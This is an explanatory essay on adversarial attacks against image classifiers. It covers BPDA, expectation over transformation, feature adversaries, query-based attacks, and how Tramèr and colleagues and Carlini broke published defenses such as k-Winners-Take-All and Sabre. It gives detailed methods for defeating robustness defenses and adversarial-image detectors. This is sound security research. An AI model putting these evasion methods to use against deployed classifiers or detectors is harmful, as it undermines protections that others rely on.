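A better loss is no help when some step in the classifier blocks the gradient before it reaches the image. The rounding step added to the three-coordinate cat classifier did this, and the trick of leaving it out of the gradient calculation is the simplest form of BPDA, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A network computes its answer in a forward pass from image to label, and a backward pass then works out the gradient from label to image.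 In the backward pass, the attacker replaces the troublesome step r with a smooth function that gives similar results. If r changes the image only a little, the identity function will do:

∇ₓ f(r(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = r(x)

For the rounding classifier, the approximate gradient is the weights, (2, −1, 3). Suppose the first coordinate starts at 0.40 and the attacker lowers it by 0.01 per step. At first the rounded value stays at 0.4 and the score does not change. Once the coordinate falls below 0.35, it rounds to 0.3 and the score drops by 0.2.

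The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker should also make the replacement only in the backward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made it in both passes, which amounts to attacking a different classifier, the attack was useless against one defense and many times less effective against another.

They used another method for defenses that clean an image by running a long optimization, which can make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the cleaning step leaves every image h(z) unchanged. The attacker then searches over z and doesn't have to differentiate through the cleaning step.

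### Averaging over randomness

Some defenses transform each image at random before classifying it, for example by resizing it. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for most others. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the gradient of the average loss, which equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(tₖ(x)), y)

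E is the average over the random transformation t, and t₁ to tₙ are n independent draws of it.

Suppose that, for one coordinate, the gradient is +5 in a quarter of the draws and −1 in the rest. The average is 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1 = +0.5, so the attacker should raise the coordinate. But PGD under an L∞ limit uses only the gradient's sign, so with a single draw per step it would lower the coordinate three times out of four. Running it longer would move the coordinate further in the wrong direction. If the attacker averages 100 draws before taking the sign, the step is right more than 95 percent of the time, but each step takes 100 gradient computations instead of one.

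Expectation over transformation (EOT) was first developed to make adversarial objects that still fool a classifier when the camera moves or the light changes, which earlier adversarial images often failed to do. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) treated viewpoint, lighting and printing errors as random transformations and averaged over them when altering an object's surface. They printed a toy turtle this way and photographed it 100 times from various angles. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, some other wrong class in 16 and a turtle in 2. A similarly altered baseball was labeled an espresso in only 59 of 100. The following year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied the same averaging to attack randomized defenses, where the defender supplies the transformations.

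### Imitating another image from the inside

The losses described so far act on the classifier's output. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at an inner layer instead. They took a source image x and an unrelated guide image g, and looked for an altered copy of x that the network represents in nearly the same way as g:

minimize ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

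φₖ(x) is the vector of activations at layer k, and they usually set δ to 10 on the 0–255 colour scale. The result is a feature adversary. A person sees the source, while the network's activations resemble those for the guide.

The formula contains no class labels, but the predicted label changes anyway. In a test on 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, the network never gave the altered image the source's class, and in 95 percent of cases it gave the guide's. The altered image's activations also looked ordinary. In 71 percent of pairs for the main network studied, the altered image had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as the guide among training images of the guide's class. Adversarial images made to cause a wrong label did not have such ordinary activations.

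To evade a detector that looks for unusual activations, an attacker can imitate the activations of a natural image from another class (the guide). Pursuing this one goal can produce both a wrong label and inconspicuous activations, so the attacker doesn't have to balance two losses or alternate between them as in the orthogonal PGD of Bryniarski and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues found these attacks, called feature adversaries, effective against many detection defenses. On some low-resolution images and handwritten digits, however, Sabour and colleagues had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

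### Attacks that need only the model's answers

An attacker who cannot see the weights has no backward pass. A score-based attack makes do with the probabilities or scores that the model returns. ZOO, which *Back in Black* (2021) lists among the first attacks of this kind, estimates slopes by trial:

∂L/∂xⱼ ≈ [ L(x + h·eⱼ) − L(x − h·eⱼ) ] / 2h

The vector eⱼ changes only coordinate j, and h is a small number. Estimating every slope for one CIFAR-10 image this way takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries, whereas a white-box attacker gets them all from one backward pass.

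A decision-based attack uses only the model's final label. Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced one, the Boundary Attack, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts from an image that the model already mislabels, however different from the original, and moves at random along the boundary between right and wrong labels, getting closer to the original. PGD instead starts near the original and looks for an error. Brendel and colleagues used the Boundary Attack on two commercial Clarifai models whose workings they could not inspect.

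Later decision-based attacks returned to using gradients, and are gradient-free only in the sense that the attacker has to estimate the gradient instead of being given it. HopSkipJump, as *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) describes it, estimates the gradient from yes-or-no answers at the boundary. The attacker tries many small random changes at a boundary point and notes which ones give a wrong label. The average of the changes that do, minus the average of those that don't, points roughly across the boundary. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a collection of 29 attacks based on scores or labels, also describes decision-based methods that combine gradient estimation with a choice of step size and a binary search.

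Score-based and decision-based attacks are also useful to attackers who have the weights. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes found that one of these attacks could optimize a loss that was hard to differentiate. In that case the threat model is still white-box, and only the source of the search direction changes.

A transfer attack, in which the attacker crafts the images on another model, needs neither the target's gradients nor its scores. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, with the constant κ in the margin loss raised to 40 so that the network would misclassify them with very high confidence. These examples fooled a distilled network essentially every time, which broke distillation again without using the distilled network's gradients. Transfer between two ordinary networks needed a κ of only about 20.

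### Hundreds of attacks from six components

If attacks are made of interchangeable parts, one can list the parts and build every combination. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) did this with the parts of eight well-known white-box attacks. They divided each attack into a surface, which determines the direction to change the image, and a traveler, which moves the image.

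| Component | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: loss | Cross-entropy; margin loss; margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits; none | 4 |
| Surface: saliency map, a rule for weighting coordinates | From the attack JSMA; from the attack DeepFool; none | 3 |
| Surface: norm | L0 (number of coordinates changed); L2; L∞ | 3 |
| Traveler: random start | Yes; no | 2 |
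| Traveler: change of variables that keeps pixel values valid | Yes; no | 2 |
| Traveler: optimizer | Gradient descent; Adam; two from AutoAttack | 4 |

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were unexplored. The team ran them on seven datasets, including images, network traffic and malware.

Some of the unexplored attacks were better than the well-known ones. On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues measured how large a change each attack needed to push accuracy below 1 percent. PGD needed a change of 0.29 and ranked 49th of the 192 L∞ attacks, the best of which needed 0.22. The best L2 attack needed half the change that the Carlini–Wagner attack did.

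However, no attack was best overall. Under one L2 threat model on MNIST, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. The best loss also depended on the model. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, plain cross-entropy beat the rescaled margin loss in 96 percent of paired comparisons, perhaps because the networks had been trained with cross-entropy. The margin loss fixes a particular failure, and an evaluator who always prefers it can end up with a weaker attack.

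The count of 568 attacks is a poor measure of invention. A fifth optimizer would have given Sheatsley and colleagues 144 more attacks without any new idea about classifiers. But the rankings are a reason to test defenses against more than the named attacks, since known components may combine into a considerably stronger one.

### Three meanings of "new"

People who call an attack new may mean that it contains a new technique, combines known parts in a way nobody had tried, or taught them something they did not know. The 568 attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues compared are new only as combinations, and the researchers learned from the comparison rather than from any single attack.

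Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation with a new loss, but a known attack with one small change could also have broken it. They pointed out that an attacker could restore the cross-entropy gradients by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T again. With that change, the method that Szegedy and colleagues had used to find the first adversarial examples in deep networks would no longer fail. A single-step attack still failed after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

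It would have shown much the same thing about distillation. Papernot and colleagues reported that raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 91 to 0.5 percent. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack, they found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example. Higher temperatures had made the old attacks fail, but the adversarial examples were still about as close as before. Any attack that got past the vanishing gradients could have shown this.

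Feature adversaries were a surprising discovery made with ordinary tools. Sabour and colleagues found them by minimizing a squared distance with a standard optimizer. A leading explanation of adversarial examples at the time was that networks behave too much like linear functions, so that many tiny changes add up, as in the linear cat classifier. To test whether this explained their images, they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source and ran the search again. The representation's distance to the guide never fell below 80 percent of its original value, whereas on the real network it fell to 50 percent or less for most layers. The search also succeeded on untrained networks with random weights, which suggests that this weakness comes at least partly from the architecture.

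A technique can also be new in one field and old in another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note that the simplest form of BPDA, with the identity function in the backward pass, amounts to the straight-through estimator from 2013. Their contribution was to use it against defenses and generalize it to any layer with a smooth approximation.

### Is every attack just "maximize some loss"?

Every attack maximizes some loss over the set of allowed images, so we can't use that fact to decide which attacks are new, or to argue that none are. For example, if the loss is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right, any successful attack maximizes it, including a lucky guess.

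It also leaves out the difficulty of finding the maximum. The gradient of the 0-or-1 loss is zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot optimize it. The attacker needs skill to replace it with a loss that leads a search to the same images.

Carlini and Wagner's experiments show how much this replacement matters. They compared seven losses, including the margin computed from the logits and the same margin computed from the probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so both margins reach zero on the same images, and the two attacks formally solve the same problem. On an undefended MNIST network with random target classes, the logit version succeeded every time, while the probability version succeeded in 44 to 74 percent of cases, depending on how the search kept pixel values in range.

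Sometimes replacing the loss also changes the problem being solved. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations of defenses had used an inconsistent loss, meaning that a higher value did not reliably bring the attacker closer to success. Even a perfect optimizer could maximize such a loss without finding an adversarial example. A different optimizer or more compute cannot fix this, so switching to gradient descent on a different loss may be enough to make a failed attack succeed.

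The sceptic is still right that novelty depends on the level of description. Described in enough detail, every attack is new. Nobody before Carlini, for example, had subtracted eight times the similarity to a honeypot signature from a cross-entropy loss. To answer the question, we have to fix both a level of description and a date. For instance, we can list the techniques published by the time the defense appeared and ask whether the attack needs anything else. By this test, EOT was new in 2017 and routine by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses and reported that well-known tools had been enough for all of them.

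The list has to be broad enough for the defense being attacked. Sheatsley and colleagues' list would be too short for many defenses, since it has no loss for evading a detector and mentions BPDA only as a possible addition. Even with a good list, people could disagree about whether techniques borrowed from other fields count as new. But a good list gives a fairly clear answer in the honeypot case. Any reasonable list in 2020 would have included the weighted sum. The alternating attack with its orthogonal step was a new technique, though projecting one vector away from another is elementary geometry.

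## What does a break by a known method show?

By 2020 the published attack techniques covered most kinds of defense, and designers could have tried any of them before submitting a paper. When one of these techniques later breaks their defense, the result can refute several different claims:

- the reported number, for example a robust accuracy of 50 percent at a limit of 8/255
- the evaluation, meaning the designers' belief that their own attacks were strong enough to support that number
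- the proposed mechanism, which is their account of why the defense should work
- the family of ideas behind the mechanism, such as hiding gradients or combining several classifiers

Enough adversarial examples within the perturbation limit refute the robust accuracy claimed for a defense and show that its evaluation missed something. To refute the defense's proposed mechanism, the attacker also has to explain why the attack works, and even then a better version of the same idea may resist attack.

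### Thirteen defenses and no new tools

In early 2020 Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. They chose defenses that illustrated distinct ideas, taking only one when two looked likely to fail for the same reason, and reported on every defense they chose. They offered all the designers a chance to check the results. Twelve of the thirteen groups confirmed them, and one did not reply.

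The table gives one pair of figures per defense. Percentages are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 unless marked otherwise, mostly with a perturbation limit of 8/255 (about 0.031).

| Defense | Idea | Designers' result | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Destroy the gradient | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detect unusual reactions to noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected |
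| Generative Classifiers | Model how each class produces images | Above 0% even at 25/255 | Every attack succeeds |
| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | Compress the image first | Over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | A median of 14.8 changed pixels is enough |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | Train with another loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Let many classifiers spell out a code word | 57% | Under 5% |
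| Ensemble Diversity | Train several classifiers to differ | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Combine classifiers of different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal Dependency | Compare transcripts of part and all of a recording | Low attack success with unlimited changes | Every attack succeeds |
| Mixup Inference | Blend the input with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
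| ME-Net | Delete pixels and reconstruct them | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Train one robust detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Test noise resistance and distance to an error | 49% of attacks detected on ImageNet | None detected |

The thirteen defenses are not a random sample, so they do not give a failure rate for published defenses. But they rely on such varied ideas that no single bad idea can account for all the failures.

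Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defense papers that included one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counts only three of the thirteen without one. But designers often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defense without adapting it enough to their own. Tramèr and colleagues found that well-known tools were enough to build a stronger attack in every case, and concluded that the problem was "methodological rather than technical".

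Tramèr and colleagues could draw this conclusion only because they used existing techniques. If each break had needed a new technique, the designers could have replied that nobody had the means to test their defenses properly at the time. Even so, one of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers listed the reliance on existing techniques as a weakness and asked how many of the thirteen defenses really needed a careful adaptive attack.

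At least one break by known methods did not depend on how the defense works. Ensemble Diversity's original evaluation used only 10 steps of PGD. Making each step three times as large cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. With 50 steps it fell to 20 percent, with 250 steps to 10, and with three attempts per image to 7. A different published attack, which starts from a badly distorted image as the Boundary Attack does, reduced accuracy to zero.

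### Recurring mistakes

Tramèr and colleagues sort their remedies into six themes, most of which apply to several defenses:

- Attack the whole defense (seven defenses). The designers of the Sparse Fourier defense made adversarial examples for the bare classifier and showed that compression repaired them. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the gradient calculation and needed about as few pixel changes as on an undefended model.
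- Find the part that matters (six). The generative classifier adds up four terms for every class, but only one of them differs much between classes. An attack on that term alone brought accuracy below 5 percent.
- Choose an objective that is easy to pursue (six). Aiming at each wrong class in turn often works better than asking for any error at all.
- Make sure that a higher loss means a better attack (five).
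- Try other search methods, and run them for long enough (five).
- Use a strong attack in adversarial training (three). ME-Net with adversarial training ended at 32 percent, while adversarial training alone gives the same architecture over 40 percent.

The defense Asymmetrical Adversarial Training shows how an attack with a reasonable loss can fail. In one version, each class has a detector that scores the image, and the highest score decides the label. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the scores are 3 for the correct class "cat", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "dog". A change that adds 2 to all three scores raises the attacker's loss from 1 to 3, but the label is still "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead maximized the lead of one chosen wrong class over the others. They had expected this defense to hold because its designers "seemed to have done everything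 right".

They place simplicity above these six themes. They start as close as possible to plain gradient descent and add a component only when the simpler attack fails. A simple attack can fail for only a few reasons, which the evaluator can check, whereas if an attack with four loss terms and two approximations fails, the defense may be robust or any of the parts may be at fault. A simple attack that succeeds is also more useful, because it shows how little was needed to break the defense.

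Carlini was less charitable in his own account, writing that "there isn't some new deep lesson to be learned" from how these defenses broke, and that they failed in basically the same way as earlier ones, by making gradient descent difficult. This is too sweeping. In the joint paper, he and his co-authors found no sign of gradient masking in Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, and they call inconsistent losses a deeper problem than losses that are hard to optimize. His claim that there is no new deep lesson is more defensible when applied to adversarial examples themselves, since most of the themes concern how to search for them.

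### What can survive a break

Tramèr and colleagues say they do not consider the underlying techniques worthless. Some version of them may improve robustness, but its designers would need a strong adaptive evaluation to show that it does.

Their results for ME-Net show why the caution is justified. This defense deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image and classifies the result. Its designers had used BPDA to handle the reconstruction's missing gradient, but had not averaged over the random deletions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients per step, which cut the accuracy of the version without adversarial training from 35 to 15 percent. They then attacked the classifier without the reconstruction and could not get its accuracy below 10 percent, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. They call this "quite remarkable" and take it as support for the designers' intuition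 that training on damaged and repaired images makes a network somewhat more robust. So the break showed that ME-Net's reported accuracy was too high and its evaluation was flawed, but the follow-up partly supported its mechanism.

Mixup Inference blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's predictions. The underlying classifier was already trained for robustness and had 42.5 percent accuracy under attack without the blending. The designers reported about 57 percent with it, against an attack adapted to the defense. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 43.9 percent. The remaining gain of 1.4 points might also have disappeared under a longer attack, which they thought would take too much computation to run. The break therefore shows that the blending added almost no robustness.

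### A network without useful gradients

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, 2019) did on purpose what other designers had done by accident. Networks usually pass each layer's output through ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that keeps only the k largest values in the whole layer.

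Suppose a layer outputs (0.9, 0.51, 0.50, 0.1), k is 2, and the next layer multiplies these values by (1, 4, −4, 2) and adds them up. Only the two largest values, 0.9 and 0.51, remain, so the sum is 0.9 + 2.04 = 2.94. If a tiny change to the image turns the output into (0.9, 0.50, 0.51, 0.1), the third value replaces the second and the sum drops to 0.9 − 2.04 = −1.14. With ReLU, the same change would move the sum only from 1.14 to 1.06.

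Xiao and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the wider a layer is, the smaller the change to the input needed to alter its set of winners. The network's output therefore jumps almost everywhere, and the gradient does not exist at a jump. Training still works because the jumps are much sparser when the weights change than when the image does. They aimed to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". BPDA had broken earlier defenses of this kind, but Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth function that could substitute for theirs, and they expected the errors of any substitute to accumulate from layer to layer.

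They reported 50.0 percent robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network and 13.1 percent for an ordinarily trained one. Their attacks ran for 20 to 40 steps without restarts. For an attacker without access to the network's gradients, they tried only adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which is often a weak attack.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted how the classifier's scores changed as they moved an image slightly in a random direction. The scores stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1 percent. A gradient describes only the level on which it is computed, so it doesn't show how the scores change from one level to the next.

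To see the staircase, the attacker has to compare points several stairs apart. The usual way is to draw random changes δ₁ to δₙ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and estimate the slope from the values of the loss:

g(x) ≈ (1 / 2σ²n) · Σⱼ [ L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ) ] · δⱼ

If the loss is higher at x + δⱼ than at x − δⱼ, the sum moves towards δⱼ; otherwise, it moves away. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random points for each step, with σ = 8/255, and took 100 steps. The attack required two million evaluations of the network per image, but every part of it was already known. Accuracy fell to 0 percent for the ordinary network and 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one.

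Their paper is ambiguous about how the attack estimates slopes. The text proposes using differences in the loss, as above, but the printed formula averages gradients computed at the random points. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the attack as gradient averaging, and notes that Tramèr and colleagues suggested but did not test an attack based on queries alone. On a perfect staircase the averaged gradients would all be zero, so anyone who rebuilds the attack is safer comparing loss values.

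The break shows that the reported numbers were wrong and the evaluation behind them was flawed. The proposed mechanism is partly right, because the jumps do disrupt PGD as Xiao and colleagues said they would, but this does not make the network robust, as they had inferred. The defense also weakened adversarial training. PGD could not find damaging images during training either, so the network never learned to resist them, and its accuracy under attack ended far below the 40 percent or more that adversarial training alone achieves with this architecture.

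The failure of k-Winners-Take-All is also evidence against gradient-masking defenses in general. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had argued in 2018 that masking is a fundamental flaw, and Tramèr and colleagues chose to test k-Winners-Take-All because its success would have contradicted that view. The defense's designers had carried gradient masking further than anyone else, so its failure is stronger evidence than the failure of another defense that masked gradients by accident.

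### Two tests that an attacker should not pass together

The detection defense of Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, rests on two facts about ordinary photographs. Random noise rarely changes their label, yet a search along the gradient quickly finds a nearby image with a different label. The detector therefore applies two tests:

- It adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the classifier's probabilities change too much.
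- It runs a gradient attack on the image and rejects it if the attack needs too many steps to change the label.

Ordinary attacks stop just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily restores the correct label, so their images fail the noise test. An attacker can push the image deeper into the wrong class to resist noise, but then changing its label takes many steps. Yu and colleagues optimized images for 400 steps against the noise test and found that the number of steps needed to change their labels barely overlapped with the number for real photographs. They concluded that attackers face a "fundamental trade-off". Against their strongest attacks, the detector still caught 49 percent of adversarial ImageNet pictures at a false positive rate of 20 percent, while earlier detectors caught none.

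Their strongest attack used a loss with four terms, one for the wrong label, one for the noise test and two for the step count. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could satisfy all four at once. They also found it odd that, at a limit of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32 percent with the margin loss, since the choice of loss normally changes the success rate by a few points.

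The gap arose because Yu and colleagues' code left out the sign function of standard PGD and multiplied the step size by the raw gradient. For the cross-entropy loss, that gradient can have a length of around 1 when the classifier is undecided, but 10⁻⁵ or less when it is confident, so the image hardly moves. The gradient of the margin loss varies much less, so the missing sign function weakened the attack that used it less. Yu and colleagues told Tramèr's team that the omission was deliberate.

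The same code runs inside the detector, where the number of steps is supposed to indicate how far an image is from an error. Without the sign, an image close to the boundary can still need many steps because its gradient is small. Tramèr and colleagues think the defense would probably have been more effective with the standard method.

They did not use a four-term loss in their own attack. They ran 100 steps of standard PGD to get an image x′ that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, and then looked along the straight line between the original x and x′:

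x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

At α = 0 this is the original, and at α = 1 it is the confident error. They hoped to find an image in between that was far enough from the boundary to withstand noise but close enough to pass the step test. They first tried 1,000 values of α and sometimes missed the right one, because it could be below 0.0001. A binary search works better. It tries the midpoint, moves towards x if the image fails only the step test and towards x′ if it fails only the noise test, and repeats. (The printed procedure has these two directions the wrong way round.) Fourteen halvings narrow α down to a range narrower than 0.0001. If an image fails both tests, the attacker starts again with a new x′.

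Accuracy fell to 0 percent on CIFAR-10 and below 1 percent on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The attack combines PGD, a straight line and repeated halving, and only the combination is new, though Tramèr and colleagues call it a new type of adaptive attack.

The break refutes both the reported detection rate and the idea behind the detector. Yu and colleagues had postulated that adversarial images can't easily combine the two properties, but the binary search finds images that do. This result applies to the detector as Yu and colleagues built it, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a version with the sign would resist better.

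Another case suggests that the problem extends beyond this one design. The Odds are Odd also tests how the classifier's scores react to noise. PGD tends to produce overconfident errors, while attacks that minimize the change to the image produce errors close to the decision boundary, and the detector recognizes both. Tramèr and colleagues made images with logits resembling those of a normal image from another class, and the detector caught only 17 percent of them. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none. They call it a common misconception that all adversarial examples share the peculiarities of the standard attacks. The honeypot defense relied on a similar inference.

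### Sabre and the impossible numbers

Sabre, a defense accepted at the security conference IEEE S&P 2024, transforms each image before classifying it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0 percent by changing one line of the designers' evaluation code.

He had reason to expect this from the published results. As he explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), the designers reported over 60 percent accuracy on MNIST under changes of up to 0.5 per pixel. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so changes of that size can turn every digit into the same grey square. No classifier can tell which digit a grey square used to be, so with ten digits it will be right about 10 percent of the time. A higher reported accuracy must come from a weak attack or a mistake.

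The designers also reported 83 percent accuracy on unaltered images and 94 percent under attack. They explained that the defense improves accuracy by removing noise from its inputs. Carlini replied that in that case an attacker who left the images alone would do more damage than the attacks in the paper. His objection is decisive because leaving an image unchanged is always within the limit, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The designers may be right about why accuracy rose, but the 94 percent figure cannot be a measure of robustness.

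Other defenses besides Sabre had reported such figures. Error Correcting Codes, one of the thirteen defenses of 2020, reported nearly 40 percent accuracy at the same limit of 0.5 and cited the curve as evidence against gradient masking. Another defense paper, which IEEE S&P accepted in 2023, reported that attacks succeeded only about 30 percent of the time with changes of 2.5 per pixel, on a scale that ends at 1.

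The one-line error in Sabre's code was in its use of BPDA, a technique invented to defeat gradient masking. The designers had used it to replace the gradient of their transformation with an approximation, although the real gradient was available and made the attack stronger. When Carlini removed the replacement, the attack broke the defense.

When Carlini reported this, the designers replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and sent a version that also rounds pixel values. In the code he shows, how coarsely it rounds depends on the attacker's limit. For the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, every pixel becomes 0 or 1, and for 8/255, pixels are rounded to one decimal place. Rounding can protect handwritten digits, since a black pixel that the attacker raises to 0.3 still rounds to 0. In a colour photograph, it can enlarge the attacker's change. If the attacker raises a value from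 0.44 to 0.47, the rounded value goes from 0.4 to 0.5, so a change of 0.03 becomes one of 0.1.

Rounding blocks the gradient, and this time the designers had not used BPDA where the attack needed it. Carlini added it, again in one line, and broke the new version. The designers replied that the fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. He spent six weeks asking for details, appealed to the conference's chairs and then published his account in May 2024. Later that month the designers sent a revision that differed from the previous code by about 300 lines, and he broke it by disabling one of them. By the end of May, Carlini had broken three versions of the code, each with a one-line change, and he added the third break to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

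The designers' side of the dispute comes mostly from Carlini's reports. Their point about the incomplete release deserves some weight, because researchers sometimes publish code that differs from what they ran, and an error in the released code may not have affected the original experiments. But the impossible figures were in the paper, so the evaluation was faulty whichever code produced it. The designers also said they left the rounding out of the paper for lack of space and because it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini answered that the paper should have described the rounding if the defense needs it to work, and that otherwise the first break stands.

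The number reported for Sabre could be refuted by arithmetic before anyone attacked the defense. The breaks show that the evaluation was wrong and that none of the three versions worked as implemented. They are little evidence of whether some other way of cleaning images could help, and Carlini writes that there is "nothing new to learn" from the third break. His main conclusion is about peer review. He says that most security defenses are eventually broken, but "usually they require some interesting novel attacks", whereas the reviewers of this one could have rejected it from its own figures.

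### How much information is in another break?

Information theory can express how little a reader may learn from one more break. If someone gave an event probability p, learning that it happened gives them log₂(1/p) bits of information. The result of a fair coin toss gives one bit, and an event that was certain to happen gives none.

Suppose a reader expects known methods to break 95 percent of new heuristic defenses, those without a proof. The 95 percent is an assumption, not a measured rate.

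- A fall carries log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits.
- A survival carries log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits.

A defense's survival is about 58 times as informative as its being broken. That ratio depends entirely on how likely the reader already thought a break was, and a reader who considers both outcomes equally likely gets one bit from either. Someone who had seen none of the earlier breaks would have learned far more from the thirteen breaks of 2020 than Carlini did.

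The 4.3-bit figure also assumes a competent attack. A designer's report that the defense survived is much weaker evidence, because almost every defense paper contains such a report, including the papers that proposed the thirteen broken defenses.

The bits don't measure a break's importance either. Anyone who relies on the broken defense has to replace it, even if the break was predictable. The calculation also counts all breaks equally, although ME-Net's classifier kept some robustness of its own and Sabre kept none.

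Its main omission is the reason for the failure. Suppose the reader learns that a defense fell and also why. The information in the reason adds to that in the fall:

log₂(1/P(fall)) + log₂(1/P(reason, given a fall))

How much a reader learns from a routine attack depends on how common they expected the cause of the break to be. If they expected nine out of ten breaks to have this cause, learning the cause adds only 0.15 bits. This is roughly the case for Ensemble Diversity, whose designers had stopped their attack too early. If they expected only one break in twenty to have this cause, learning it adds 4.3 bits, and the total of 4.4 is slightly more than they would learn from the defense surviving.

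Readers can't get that extra information from a paper that reports only the final accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues criticize earlier attack papers for presenting only the attack that worked. For each of the thirteen defenses, they also describe their first hypotheses and failed attempts.

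## Which breaks taught something general about adversarial examples?

An explanation of why a defense broke is most useful when it also applies to other defenses or to adversarial examples in general. Several attack papers give such explanations, some using new techniques and others using known ones. Comparing these papers helps to settle whether a general lesson comes from the novelty of the attack or from the explanation of why the defense failed.

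### Ten detectors and the search for a signature

After defenses repeatedly failed to classify adversarial images correctly, many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. The researchers assumed that adversarial images have a property that ordinary images lack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such defenses from seven papers. They used their existing attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and where necessary gave it a new loss to evade the detector too. They measured robustness by the average L2 length of the change, which was 2.05 on an undefended MNIST network.

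| Supposed signature | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| A second network can learn to recognize adversarial images (three detectors) | Evasion takes a change of 2.26 or 2.31 | At most 34% longer changes, still invisible |
| Unusual weight on the last principal components (two defenses) | Real, but easy to avoid | No detectable difference |
| Unusual principal components in inner layers | 62% caught, with 37% false positives | 56% caught, with 40% false positives |
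| A set of adversarial images differs statistically from a set of ordinary ones | No difference found with 100 images | None found with 10,000 |
| Activations unlike those of the training images | Evasion takes a change of 3.81 | Usually the reverse |
| Predictions waver when neurons are switched off at random | Evasion takes a change of 3.68 | About five times longer changes, still invisible |
| Blurring restores the correct label | No longer change needed | |

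Principal component analysis rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much each one varies across the training set. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial images put too much weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and traced it to the black frame around each digit. The frame's pixels are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mostly of these pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. An attack that slightly changes every pixel brightens the frame, which makes the attack detectable. An attacker who knows this can leave the frame unchanged, and CIFAR-10 photographs don't have one.

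Another detector compared an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images of the predicted class, and rejected images with few close neighbours. It also worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image looked more typical than the original 80 percent of the time, even though the attacker had not tried to evade the detector.

The hardest detector to evade switched off neurons at random, ran the network about 30 times and measured how much its answers varied:

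U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

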